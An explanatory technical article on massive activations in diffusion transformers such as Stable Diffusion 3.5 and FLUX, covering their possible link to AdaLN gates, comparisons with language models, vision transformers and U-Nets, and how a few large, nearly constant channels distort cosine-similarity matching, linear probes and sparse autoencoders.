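# Massive activations in diffusion transformers and their effect on feature matching, linear probes and sparse autoencoders

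## What are massive activations, and which ways of reading a diffusion transformer do they affect?

A diffusion transformer (DiT), such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 or FLUX, is an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. It uses a transformer, the kind of network that also underlies large language models. The network represents each small patch of the image as a long list of numbers. A very few entries in that list, called massive activations, are a hundred or more times larger than the rest. The network generates good pictures with these entries in place, but they make it harder to find out what the lists represent or to use the lists for another task. For these purposes, people mostly match parts of images by how similar their lists are, or train linear probes or sparse autoencoders on the lists.

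### Denoising, timesteps and two kinds of network

Diffusion training begins by spoiling real images. It mixes an image x₀ with Gaussian noise ε, in proportions that depend on a number t, the timestep:

x_t = √r_t · x₀ + √(1 − r_t) · ε

The factor r_t falls from almost 1 at the lowest timestep to almost 0 at the highest, so a high timestep means a noisy image. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022), which introduced the DiT, used 1,000 timesteps. The network receives x_t and t and predicts the noise, and training reduces the squared difference between its prediction and the true ε. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise at the highest timestep, uses the prediction to remove a little of it, and repeats at lower and lower timesteps. Many newer models train with flow matching instead, which *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (Turri, Bucciarelli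 and colleagues, 2026) describes as learning a velocity that carries noise towards data. The network still needs the timestep as an input, because it indicates how far the sample has moved from noise to data.

Most of these generators work in a compressed space. An autoencoder first shrinks the image, for instance from 256 × 256 pixels with three colours to a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers per cell. A decoder then turns the finished grid back into pixels.

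Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL use the older denoising network, the U-Net. It consists mainly of convolutions, which combine neighbouring positions, with some attention layers at the lower resolutions. It shrinks the grid and then enlarges it again. A DiT cuts the grid into patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. With 2 × 2 patches, the 32 × 32 grid gives 256 tokens, and in Peebles and Xie's largest model each token has 1,152 coordinates, or channels. Every block of a DiT keeps the same tokens and channels, so one can follow a channel from the first block to the last. This is much harder in a U-Net because its layers change size.

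### One DiT block, in order

A DiT block has an attention half, in which tokens exchange information, and a feedforward half, which processes each token on its own. Both halves add their results to the residual stream, the running sum of block outputs that passes from block to block. If z is one token's vector in that stream, the attention half starts with adaptive layer normalization (AdaLN):

AdaLN(z) = (1 + s) · LayerNorm(z) + b

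LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the token's own channels and divides by their standard deviation. The scale s and the shift b then stretch and move every channel separately. A small side network computes s and b from the timestep and, in most models, the text. It also computes a gate α, one factor per channel, which multiplies the output of the attention layer before that output joins the stream. The feedforward half goes through the same steps with its own scale, shift and gate:

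z′ = z + α₁ · Attention(AdaLN₁(z))

z″ = z′ + α₂ · Feedforward(AdaLN₂(z′))

Papers differ on where they apply the gate α. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (Gan, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which first characterized massive activations in DiTs, applies it to the incoming stream in its two detailed equations but to the block's output in its summary equation. Peebles and Xie apply it to the output, immediately before the addition, and so does the step-by-step account in *FRDiff* (2023), a paper on speeding up diffusion models. The placement in the two detailed equations is most likely a mistake.

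Peebles and Xie initialized all gates to zero, hence the name AdaLN-Zero. Each block therefore starts training as the identity function, which the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes as important for stable training. In Peebles and Xie's design, s, b and α are the same for all image tokens, so a large gate in one channel affects that channel at every position in the image. Massive activations occur in the same channels as large gates.

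To use a DiT as a feature extractor, a researcher encodes a real photograph, adds noise at a chosen timestep, runs the network once and keeps the token vectors at a chosen block. For FLUX, Gan, Tu and colleagues chose block 28 of 57 and timestep 260 of 1,000. The researcher must also choose where in the block to take the vectors. Residual stream vectors, taken between blocks or between the two halves of one block, have not yet gone through the next AdaLN, so they carry the massive activations at full size. Just after AdaLN, the massive activations are much smaller. Two studies of FLUX features at block 28 can therefore be using quite different vectors.

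### How large is massive?

The term "massive activations" comes from research on language models. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B on short sentences and found at most four massive activations among roughly 40,000 values, the largest about 10,000 times the median. They proposed a loose criterion that an activation is massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. For DiTs, Gan and colleagues relaxed this to about 100 times the median magnitude in the feature map. The largest average values they list for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX are about 200 and 300 times the median, so they count as massive only under the relaxed criterion. Most later work on DiTs studies the same phenomenon.

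A massive activation is a single number, at one token and in one channel. A channel that holds massive activations at all or nearly all tokens is a massive channel. Turri and colleagues instead define massive channels by rank, taking the k channels with the largest absolute mean for each image and layer. In most of their experiments k = 12, which returns twelve channels whether or not any of them passes a threshold. Gan, Tu and colleagues count only one massive channel in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and two in FLUX, so a set of twelve probably includes several channels that are merely large, and results under the two definitions are not interchangeable.

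### Special tokens, background patches, fixed channels

The largest activations occur in different places in different kinds of transformer. In language models, they occur in a few fixed channels and at very few tokens. Sun and colleagues found them only at the starting token in LLaMA2-13B, at the starting token and the first full stop or line break in LLaMA2-7B, and also at words such as "and" and "of" in Mixtral-8x7B. Their values hardly depend on the input. Setting them to zero at one layer severely damaged the LLaMA2 models' performance, while setting them to their average changed almost nothing, so they work like a constant that the rest of the network relies on. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces their appearance at a token to the value of a single channel at the input of one feedforward layer.

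In vision transformers (ViTs), which recognize images rather than generate them, the anomaly was first seen as whole tokens with unusually large norms (vector lengths). *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that about 2% of the tokens in DINOv2, a widely used ViT, had roughly ten times the norm of the others. These tokens lay mostly in uniform background, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses such patches to store information about the whole image. When they added a few extra learnable tokens, called registers, the outliers no longer appeared in the patches. Sun and colleagues examined individual values in DINOv2 and CLIP, another ViT, and again found massive activations in fixed channels, at patches that varied from image to image. They dispute that registers store information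 about the image and regard them as learned constants, because replacing all register values with their averages barely changed classification accuracy.

Gan, Tu and colleagues found a third pattern in DiTs, with massive activations in the same one or two channels at every image token, whatever the image. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study from an overlapping group, reports the same pattern in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. It links the pattern to the generator's task of producing local content at every position, which leaves no background tokens idle. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing the task and observing the effect on the channels.

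Sun and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in MAE, a ViT used for recognition, where one channel was large at all tokens. They did not count this as a massive activation. They also distinguished massive activations from "outlier features", which are channels that are large at most tokens of a language model, and found no overlap between the two sets of channels in LLaMA2-7B and 13B. The massive channels of a DiT resemble outlier features more than the activations that were first called massive. Findings about massive activations in language models, such as that replacing them with their average does no harm, therefore need to be tested again on DiTs.

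Studies disagree on whether DiTs also develop outlier tokens like those in ViTs. Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026), in *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, measured nearly uniform token norms both in DiTs that work on pixels and in DiTs that work in compressed spaces. In large text-to-image models they saw only occasional outliers, which vanished in the later layers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers*, found high-norm tokens in the middle layers of DiTs that generate in the feature space of a pretrained ViT. The choice of ViT may explain part of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues' main example uses SigLIP 2, which itself produces severe outlier tokens, whereas Starodubcev and colleagues used DINOv2 features for their comparable model. Both results are compatible with massive channels, because a channel that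 is equally large at every token raises all the token norms without making any token stand out.

### Matching, probing and decomposing

Nearest-neighbour matching needs no training. Take two photographs of different cats and the token that covers the left ear in the first. Compare it with every token of the second photograph by cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The token with the highest score is the predicted left ear. The usual measure of success is the percentage of correct keypoints (PCK). At the common threshold of 0.10, a match counts as correct if it lands within a tenth of the longer side of the box around the object, so within 30 pixels for a cat 300 pixels long. If six of ten marked points land that close, PCK is 60%. Some tables pool all points and others average image by image,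 which can shift the score by a few percentage points for the same features. Cosine similarity gives each channel influence according to its size, and this is where a massive channel does its damage: it makes all tokens point in nearly the same direction.

A linear probe tests whether a property can be predicted from a vector x by a weighted sum of its channels, ŷ = Wx + c. The network stays frozen, and only W and c are learned. Darcet and colleagues used a linear probe to predict where in the image a DINOv2 token came from. It was right for 41.7% of ordinary tokens and 22.8% of high-norm ones. They inferred that the high-norm tokens had lost much of their local information. Starodubcev and colleagues probed the registers of a DiT for the image's class, and accuracy was about 90% for some registers and about 2% for others. Unlike cosine similarity, a probe can learn a small weight for a large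 channel. Massive channels may still affect the probe, because their size affects how easily training finds good weights.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to split a vector into parts that a person can interpret. Its encoder computes a long list f of activation strengths, of which only a few are above zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

f = φ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

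Each column of W_dec is one direction from a learned dictionary, and a direction together with its strength is an SAE feature. A token on a red dress might be represented as 0.9 times a "folded cloth" direction plus 0.6 times a "red" direction, plus the constant b_dec. The SAE does not name these directions. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains 150 SAEs on the residual streams of two DiTs. For each feature, it collects the image patches that activate the feature most, taken from 64 different images, and uses them as evidence of what the feature stands for.

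The function φ sets most strengths to zero, and types of SAE differ in how it does this. L1 SAEs set negative values to zero and penalize the sum of the strengths in the training loss. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest values for each token, for example 64 out of 8,192. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature and keep only the values above it. In all three types, a feature can end up dead, meaning it never activates on any input.

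*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) traces much of this feature death to channels whose average is large compared with their variation from token to token. This condition is narrower than the 100-times rule because it excludes massive channels whose values vary widely across the image. The paper's measurements come from language, vision, protein and genomic models, so applying its explanation to DiTs is an extrapolation, which experiments such as those of Xu and colleagues can test.

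## Which diffusion models have massive channels, and what sets their size?

The most exact published figures for massive channels are for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. For their work on visual correspondence, Gan and colleagues ran photographs through both networks and examined the residual stream at each patch. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has one massive channel, number 676 of 2,432, and FLUX has two, numbers 154 and 1446 of 3,072. The researchers then ranked the channels by average magnitude and listed the mean and spread across patches for a few ranks.

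| Rank of channel | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | −44.51 ± 0.50 | 40.66 ± 3.99 |
| 2nd | 2.03 ± 1.39 | −31.62 ± 8.50 |
| 10th | −0.18 ± 2.36 | −0.41 ± 3.16 |
| 20th | −0.25 ± 2.07 | 0.49 ± 2.92 |
| Median magnitude | 0.21 | 0.13 |

Magnitude drops steeply below the massive channels. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the second-largest channel averages only about 10 times the median magnitude, while in FLUX the second-largest channel is still massive, at about 240 times the median.

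Gan and colleagues call the figure after the ± sign a variance and give no formula for it. It is probably a standard deviation, as is conventional, but the numbers fit either reading. If it is a standard deviation, the mean of channel 676 lies 89 standard deviations from zero, and the means of the two FLUX channels lie about 10 and 4 away. If it is a variance, the three distances are about 63, 20 and 11 standard deviations. Channel 676 is close to constant on either reading, while the FLUX channels vary much more relative to their means.

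Gan and colleagues conclude from the small spread relative to the mean that massive activations hold little local information. The figures support this for Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the massive channel also varies less than ordinary channels in absolute terms (0.50 against roughly 2). They do not support it for FLUX, because only deviations from a channel's mean can distinguish one patch from another, and these are larger in FLUX's massive channels (3.99 and 8.50) than in its ordinary ones (about 3). Large deviations could still be noise, but Gan and colleagues report in their 2026 extension that these channels form structured maps over the image.

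### Other models, other layers

The group's next paper, *Massive Activations Are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), studied the same networks during text-to-image generation. It averaged activation magnitudes over 1,000 prompts and found a massive channel in Stable Diffusion 3 as well, channel 810 of 1,536, with values near 150. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, it reports the same channel numbers as the earlier paper, although the measurements came from blocks 20 and 22 instead of 23 and 28. The position of a massive channel thus seems to be a property of the trained network that doesn't depend on the input or the depth. One appendix passage gives channel 293 for Stable Diffusion 3, but this is most likely an error, since the rest of the paper and the 2026 extension both give 810.

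We cannot conclude from the value of 150 that the channel is over three times as massive as the one in Stable Diffusion 3.5, because the two figures come from different kinds of input and the size changes with the timestep. The paper also gives no median for Stable Diffusion 3, so we cannot calculate the ratio.

Gan and colleagues also examined DiT-XL, the largest of the original DiTs, which generates images from a class label such as "golden retriever" rather than a text prompt. They found massive activations at all its layers and also in DiTs of other sizes. Their layer-by-layer plots of Stable Diffusion 3, 3.5 and FLUX show the same. In DiT-XL, the activations appeared early in training, before 50,000 steps. This timing bears on the cause because the gates start at zero, so they and the massive channels must both develop during this early period. The published plot tracks only the activations,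 so it doesn't show which grows first.

The evidence is thinner for other models. The correspondence paper includes plots of PixArt-α, an earlier text-to-image DiT, with the same spikes in a few fixed channels. In the 2026 extension, Gan and colleagues detect massive channels automatically by averaging each channel's magnitude over tokens, timesteps and a small set of samples, then keeping the channels whose average exceeds the median channel's by a set ratio. They damped these channels in FLUX.2, in SANA, a DiT with a cheaper form of attention, and in two sizes of the video generator Wan. Output improved in every case, which suggests that these models have massive channels too, but the paper doesn't report their magnitudes. Turri and colleagues also report massive channels in Qwen-Image and SANA 1.5, but only under their rank-based definition.

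### Timestep and text

The massive activations in Stable Diffusion 3 stayed close to 150 across the 1,000 prompts. The timestep had a much larger effect than the text. Gan and colleagues found that the activations grew steadily as the timestep fell from its highest value to zero and the picture emerged from the noise. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX behaved the same way. In DiT-XL, the growth began only halfway through the range of timesteps.

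Gan and colleagues searched for the best timestep for correspondence in each model and settled on 141 of 1,000 for PixArt-α, 260 for FLUX, 340 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 380 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. All four are in the less noisy half of the range, where the massive channels have already grown. A probe or sparse autoencoder trained at a noisier timestep would receive features with smaller massive channels.

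PixArt-α is separate evidence that text matters little, because it has massive channels even though its AdaLN parameters depend only on the timestep. In models whose AdaLN uses both the timestep and the text, the timestep alone gives most of AdaLN's improvement to feature matching, and the text alone gives none.

During ordinary sampling, the timestep given to the network and the noise in the image fall together, so these findings don't show which one makes the activations grow. It may be the timestep embedding, as Gan and colleagues believe, or the cleaner input. Giving the network a fixed noisy image with a series of false timesteps could separate the two effects. Also, "independent of the text" applies only to the overall size of the activations, not to their pattern over the image. A channel can have the same average under every prompt and still be a little higher on the dog in one picture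 and on the boat in another. Turri and colleagues find that the largest channels do follow the main subject in this way.

### Do the gates cause massive channels?

Gan and colleagues trace the massive channels to the gates α in the AdaLN module. In the standard form of the DiT block, which Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *No Channels Left Behind*, also use, the gate multiplies each layer's output. After several layers, channel d of a token holds

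z[d] = z₀[d] + α₁[d] · u₁[d] + α₂[d] · u₂[d] + …

where z₀ is the embedded patch and u₁, u₂ and so on are the outputs of successive attention and feedforward layers. If the gate for channel d is large in layer after layer, and the contributions keep the same sign, they pile up. Stable Diffusion 3 has 24 blocks and therefore 48 such additions, so contributions averaging about 3 would be enough to reach 150 at the end. If the gate acted on the incoming stream instead, it would multiply the accumulated value again at every layer, and the channel would either explode or fade away.

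The evidence is a set of plots that compare the gates and activations channel by channel. Their peaks coincide in every DiT the group examined. In Stable Diffusion 3, for example, the gate has a prominent peak at channel 810. The correspondence paper presents the gates' causal role as a hypothesis. In the detail-synthesis paper, Gan and colleagues write that the gate "governs" the pattern, but their evidence is still that the peaks coincide. They did not change a gate and measure the effect on the channel.

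Large gates and massive activations would also occur together if the causation ran the other way. If a network benefits from one large constant in its residual stream, training could raise the gate in a channel because the layers already write that constant there. Something else could also cause both.

The figures for Stable Diffusion 3.5 rule out the simplest version of the gate account. A gate multiplies the values at all tokens by the same factor, so it enlarges a channel's mean and spread equally and cannot turn a channel that varies around zero into one whose mean is dozens of times its spread. Adding up many layers raises the ratio of mean to spread a little, because independent variations partly cancel, but not nearly enough. The layers must themselves write almost the same value into channel 676 at every patch, which the gate can then amplify. They may do this through a bias term,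 a learned constant that a layer adds to its output.

Park and colleagues offer the closest look at the gates themselves, although they did not measure massive activations. Their subject is SiT, a model with the DiT architecture and a flow-matching type of training. To describe how evenly the gates spread over the D channels, they use a normalized participation ratio:

nPR(α) = (Σ α_d²)² / (D · Σ α_d⁴)

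This ratio equals 1 when all gates have the same magnitude and 1/D when only one channel has a gate above zero. For the last feedforward layer of an ordinary SiT-B/2, a small model with 768 channels, the reported ratio is 0.434, averaged over 1,000 classes and 101 timesteps. The ratio would be the same if 333 channels had equal gates and the rest had gates of zero. If instead one gate stood out and the other 767 were equal, the largest could be only about six times the size of the others. SiT-B/2 may have no massive channel. If it has one at its last block, no single gate there explains a factor of 100, so either the contributions build up over many layers or the layer outputs are already large in that channel before gating. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX are much bigger models, and their gates may be far less even.

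The same study shows that the size of the gates depends strongly on how the model is trained, which suggests a test of the gate account. In SiT-XL/2, halfway through the noise range, the gate values have a standard deviation of 0.049 after ordinary training and 0.793 after training with REPA, about 16 times as much. REPA is a method that pulls the network's features towards those of a pretrained recognition model. If gates set the size of massive channels, those channels should be much larger in the REPA model, unless smaller layer outputs offset the larger gates. The weights of such models are public, so this would be easy to check.

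Park and colleagues also carried out two interventions on the gates. In the first, they made the gate magnitudes of one layer in trained models more even or more concentrated, while keeping their signs and overall length, and recorded only the effect on image quality. Repeating this while also recording the residual stream would show directly whether a massive channel shrinks when its gate does. In the second, they trained SiT-B/2 without AdaLN, and therefore without gates, supplying the timestep and class as extra tokens. After 100,000 steps, its images were only slightly worse than the standard version's, with a Fréchet inception distance (FID, where lower is better) of 47.23 against 45.41. If massive channels also appeared in this model, gates would not be necessary for them.

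Results from outside diffusion make that outcome quite likely. Language models and the recognition network MAE have no AdaLN gates, yet both develop unusually large activations. The cause of massive activations in language models is unsettled. According to *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), some researchers regard them as a side effect of the architecture, because several design changes reduce them with little or no loss of performance, while others believe they are necessary for the computation. The gate is best seen as a good marker of where a DiT's massive channels are. It probably also contributes to their size, but how much is unknown.

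The gates vary with what the model is asked to draw. Park and colleagues compared the gates in SiT-XL/2 for all pairs of 1,000 image classes. For classes that are far apart in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a tree, the gates were about 1.2 times as far apart as for the most closely related classes. With REPA training, the factor was about 1.7. So although massive activations stay nearly the same size under different prompts, the gates as a whole do not stay nearly constant. A few peak values may stay fixed while the others vary.

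### Are U-Nets free of massive channels?

Gan and colleagues write that Stable Diffusion 2.1, a U-Net, does not have massive activations, unlike the DiTs, and its features look smooth in their plots. The plots in their appendix show magnitudes after layer normalization, but this would not hide a spike in a fixed channel, since such spikes remain visible in the DiTs after the same normalization. The contrast looks real for the features plotted, but it is based on one U-Net, and the paper gives no maximum or median magnitude for it.

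Researchers who work on quantization have good reason to look for outliers, and they have found some in U-Nets. Quantization stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. With 8 bits, only 256 levels cover the range from the smallest value to the largest, so one huge value makes the steps coarse and most ordinary values end up close to zero.

Ryu, Park and Shim (*DGQ*, 2025) found activation outliers in Stable Diffusion 1.4, concentrated in particular channels in some layers and at particular pixels in others. Their locations differed between layers but stayed the same when the prompt or random seed changed. Zeroing one outlier per layer damaged the images much more than zeroing one random value. Ryu and colleagues suspect that the outliers result from specific architectural choices combined with long training without constraints on activations.

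These outliers resemble the massive channels of DiTs in some ways, such as their fixed positions, but no single channel stands out at every depth. It is impossible to say whether they are massive, because Ryu and colleagues define an outlier only as a very high or very low value and do not report its ratio to the median. The measurements also differ, because quantization deals with the numbers that enter each layer, often after a normalization step, whereas Gan and colleagues' figures for DiTs describe the residual stream before normalization.

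*MixDQ* (Zhao, Ning and colleagues, 2024) reports an outlier of magnitude 823.5 in SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of the Stable Diffusion XL U-Net, where the comparable values are between 10 and 15. The outlier occurs at the first token of the prompt's embedding, which marks the beginning of the sentence, and it comes from CLIP, the separate transformer that encodes the prompt. This token's embedding is the same for every prompt, so Zhao and colleagues compute its contribution once and leave it out of the quantization. The outlier resembles the massive activations that language models have at their starting token, and it is not evidence about the U-Net's image features.

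The text outlier also makes it risky to infer the size of image outliers from the damage that quantization does. Ryu and colleagues report that quantizing weights and activations to 8 bits with an existing method, TFMQ, raised the FID of Stable Diffusion 1.4 only from 14.44 to 18.85. The same method raised the FID of SDXL-Turbo from 21.25 to 111.69 and left its images almost unrelated to the prompts. Because the images lost their link to the prompts, the sentence marker is at least as good an explanation as enormous outliers in the larger U-Net's image features. There appear to be no comparable figures for the image features of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the standard SDXL.

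Several features of the U-Net architecture could plausibly lead to fewer massive channels. A constant can accumulate over dozens of additions to a DiT's unbroken residual stream, whereas a U-Net's changing layer sizes break the running sum into short stretches. The Stable Diffusion U-Nets also have no AdaLN gates; the timestep enters their convolutional blocks as an added vector. Those blocks use group normalization, which computes a mean and a standard deviation for a small group of channels over all positions, so one huge channel would rescale only its own group. In a DiT, LayerNorm covers all channels of a token, so a huge channel affects the scale of every other channel and could more easily supply a global constant if the network needs one.

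None of this has been tested directly in diffusion models, and experiments with residual streams in other models have had mixed results. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, language models with two residual streams instead of one still developed massive activations. In *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026), a standard transformer developed them after its seventh layer, while two versions with redesigned residual connections had none of significant size. The design of the residual stream can evidently affect whether massive activations develop, but dividing the stream is not enough to prevent them.

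"Less severe" therefore describes U-Nets better than "absent". Stable Diffusion 1.4 has outliers at fixed places and depends on them. But DiTs are the only diffusion models so far reported to have a channel that is a hundred times the median at every position and through the whole depth of the network. The evidence for "less severe" is mostly how the Stable Diffusion 2.1 plots look. Applying the 100-times rule to every layer of two or three U-Nets would give a firmer answer with little effort.

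### Distilled models

Many current generators are distilled, meaning they are trained to reach in a few steps a result that takes their teacher model dozens. Turri and colleagues tested five models, including two distilled DiTs, FLUX.1-schnell (one step) and FLUX.2-klein (four steps). The other three were FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image (28 steps each) and SANA 1.5 (20 steps). In all five, a small set of channels accounted for most of the total magnitude, and zeroing the top channels harmed the images far more than zeroing the same number of the smallest channels. Distillation therefore does not remove the concentration. The paper tabulates no magnitudes, so the size of the channels in the distilled models remains unknown.

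It also doesn't list channel numbers. These would make it easy to check whether channels 154 and 1446 are massive in both FLUX.1-schnell and FLUX.1-dev, since both models have 57 blocks. The one available comparison suggests that distilled models may use their large channels differently. The maps formed by these channels match the main subject best at layer 11 in FLUX.1-dev and at layer 56, the last, in FLUX.1-schnell. The models also use different numbers of steps, which could explain this difference too.

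FLUX.1-dev is also distilled, in another sense. It was trained to imitate in one run the result of classifier-free guidance, a standard way to make images follow the prompt, which runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. For some of their experiments, Gan and colleagues used a variant in which further training had undone this distillation. They still list channels 154 and 1446 in their settings for FLUX, so this kind of retraining apparently leaves the massive channels where they were.

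Among U-Nets, Zhao and colleagues found that quantization hurts SDXL-Turbo more than it hurts 30-step SDXL, and that it hurts SDXL-Turbo more with one step than with two. They attribute this to the lack of later steps that could correct quantization errors, so the result is not evidence that distillation enlarges outliers.

Zeroing the massive channels in FLUX.1-schnell ruins its images, even though the model runs for a single step at the highest noise level. In the multi-step models, massive activations are smallest at that level and grow as the noise falls. Distillation may have made these channels large from the start, or they may matter even when they are far below their full size. Measuring channels 154 and 1446 in FLUX.1-schnell and FLUX.1-dev, both at the highest timestep, would distinguish the two explanations.

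## Why do a few large, nearly constant channels spoil matching by cosine similarity?

A channel that has the same value at every token cannot help tell tokens apart, but a massive one still strongly affects their cosine similarity, because the measure divides by the length of each vector and the massive channel makes up most of that length.

### From angle to distance

Split each token into its value M in the massive channel and a remaining part, u for the query and v for a candidate. If both tokens have the same M, their cosine is

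cos = (M² + u·v) / √((M² + |u|²)(M² + |v|²))

Divide top and bottom by M². The top becomes 1 + u·v/M². If |u| and |v| are small compared with M, the bottom is close to 1 + (|u|² + |v|²)/(2M²). To the same accuracy, the quotient is

cos ≈ 1 − (|u|² + |v|² − 2u·v)/(2M²) = 1 − |u − v|²/(2M²)

All similarities are therefore close to 1. With M = 45 and remaining parts of length 10, two tokens have a similarity of 0.953 if their remaining parts are perpendicular, and 0.906 even if those parts point in opposite directions. The ranking also changes. The cosine of u and v alone depends only on the angle between them, but with the large channels included, the highest-scoring candidate is the one at the smallest Euclidean distance from the query.

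These lengths are realistic for Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose massive channel averages −44.51 (the sign doesn't matter because M is squared). If its other 2,431 channels followed a normal distribution with the reported median magnitude of 0.21, the rest of a token's vector would have a length of about 15.

Take a query whose remaining part has length 10. Candidate A points in exactly the same direction and has length 20. Candidate B has length 10 and a cosine of 0.8 with the query. Without the massive channel, A wins by 1.0 to 0.8. With M = 45, the scores are

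A: (2025 + 200) / √(2125 × 2425) ≈ 0.980

B: (2025 + 80) / 2125 ≈ 0.991

and B wins, because its squared distance from the query is 40 and A's is 100. If direction encodes the object part and length only how strongly the network expresses it, this is a wrong match. Short vectors benefit in general. A nearly featureless token, with a remaining part of length 1 perpendicular to the query, scores 0.976, almost as much as A.

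The reversal depends on the candidates' remaining parts having different lengths. If every remaining part has length L, then |u − v|² = 2L²(1 − cos(u, v)), so distance and angle give the same order. Cosine similarities crowding near 1 would then be harmless in exact arithmetic. The channel must also be large enough for the reversal to occur. In the example, B overtakes A only once M exceeds about 16. How much damage a constant channel does in a real DiT thus depends on how much the lengths of the remaining parts vary, which is hard to infer from total token norms. The total norms of A and B are 49.2 and 46.1, a difference of 7%, although one remaining part is twice as long as the other. Similar variation could exist in the DiTs where Starodubcev and colleagues measured nearly uniform norms.

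### Uneven channels and rounded scores

Real massive channels vary slightly between tokens, but this matters little when there is only one. Raising M by 10% at one token changes cosine similarity about as much as shrinking the rest of that token's vector by 10%, and in Stable Diffusion 3.5 the spread is only about 1% of M.

FLUX is more vulnerable because it has two massive channels. If their ratio differs between two tokens, the vectors point in different directions even when all other channels are identical. If the spreads Gan and colleagues published are standard deviations and the two channels vary independently, the resulting difference between two typical tokens has a length of about 10, the same as the example query without its massive channels. This lowers the cosine by about 0.02, as much as candidate A loses. If the spreads are variances, the difference is about 3.7 and lowers the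 cosine by less than 0.003.

Rounding adds another error. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, stores only seven binary digits after the leading one, so the scores it can represent between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0039 apart. In the example, all tokens with remaining parts of length 10 score between 0.906 and 1, and BF16 can represent only 25 different values in that range. A 960-pixel image, the size Gan and colleagues used, gives 3,600 tokens after eightfold compression and 2 × 2 patching. Many of them must tie, and the token chosen as the best match may then depend only on the order in which the program lists them.

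Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such ties in text search in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*. For two models that compare texts by multiplying their vectors, the order of tied results could shift nDCG@10, a ranking score out of 100, by an average of 1.9 and 4.6 points. Converting the finished vectors to 32-bit numbers before the comparison removed this uncertainty with almost no overhead. The same step would break the ties in DiT matching, but the ranking would still follow distance. Whether ties have affected published DiT scores depends on the number format used in the final comparison.

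### Rogue dimensions in language models

Researchers knew of this problem in language models before anyone described it in DiTs. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine of two tokens into one term per channel, uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖‖v‖), and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, one to five "rogue dimensions" dominated the sum. The effect was most extreme in the eleventh layer of XLNet, where random tokens had an average cosine of 0.981 and a single channel supplied 99.6% of it, compared with the 96% of B's score that the massive channel supplies in the worked example.

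A high average cosine does not prove that the ranking is wrong. Timkey and van Schijndel argued that a large but constant channel would add a constant to every cosine, leaving the differences between pairs to the rest of the vector. They were right that the other channels determine the ranking, but they overlooked that those channels do so by distance instead of angle, which matters when the length of the rest of the vector varies.

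The rogue dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel found were worse than nearly constant channels because they had both a large mean and a large variance. When they removed the top channel from XLNet's last layer, the resulting cosine similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original ones. FLUX's massive channels resemble these rogue dimensions more than Stable Diffusion 3.5's single massive channel does. Removing the rogue dimensions from the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed the models' predictions, whereas removing massive channels inside a DiT damages its images.

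Timkey and van Schijndel corrected for this by standardizing every channel, subtracting its average over the corpus and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosine similarities then agreed better with human judgements of word similarity in nearly all layers, and the last layers, which had done poorly before, did about as well as the middle ones. Subtracting the average alone helped in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three channels with very high variance still determined the differences between pairs.

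*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) gives evidence from nineteen text encoders that a few dominant directions make cosine similarity less accurate. In nine of the encoders, variance was concentrated in a few directions. Removing the ten directions of greatest variance from these nine raised the average rank correlation between cosine and the reference labels from 0.324 to 0.417, while removing ten random directions made little difference to how far cosine lagged behind other measures. In the other ten encoders, whose variance was more even, removing the top directions lowered the correlation by 0.014, so those directions held useful information.

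Parupudi treats cosine similarity as potentially unreliable when the most variable channel accounts for a large share of the total variance. This test would miss the massive channel of Stable Diffusion 3.5, which varies less than many ordinary channels but distorts cosine similarity through its large average. For DiTs, a test should also include the channels' averages.

### The remedies as operations

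The table shows the results of applying five operations to candidates A and B, assuming that M is exactly 45 at every token and that the ordinary channels average zero and vary equally. For AdaLN, the assumed multiplier 1 + s is 0.02 in the massive channel and 1 elsewhere, with no shift.

| Operation | A | B | Removes | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.980 | 0.991 | nothing | everything |
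| Centering | 1.000 | 0.800 | each channel's average | deviations from the average, at full size |
| Per-channel standardization | 1.000 | 0.800 | averages and differences in spread | each channel's pattern, at equal weight |
| LayerNorm per token | 0.980 | 0.991 | the token's mean and length | the massive channel's dominance |
| AdaLN with a small scale | 0.999 | 0.802 | most of the massive channel's size | a faint copy of its pattern |
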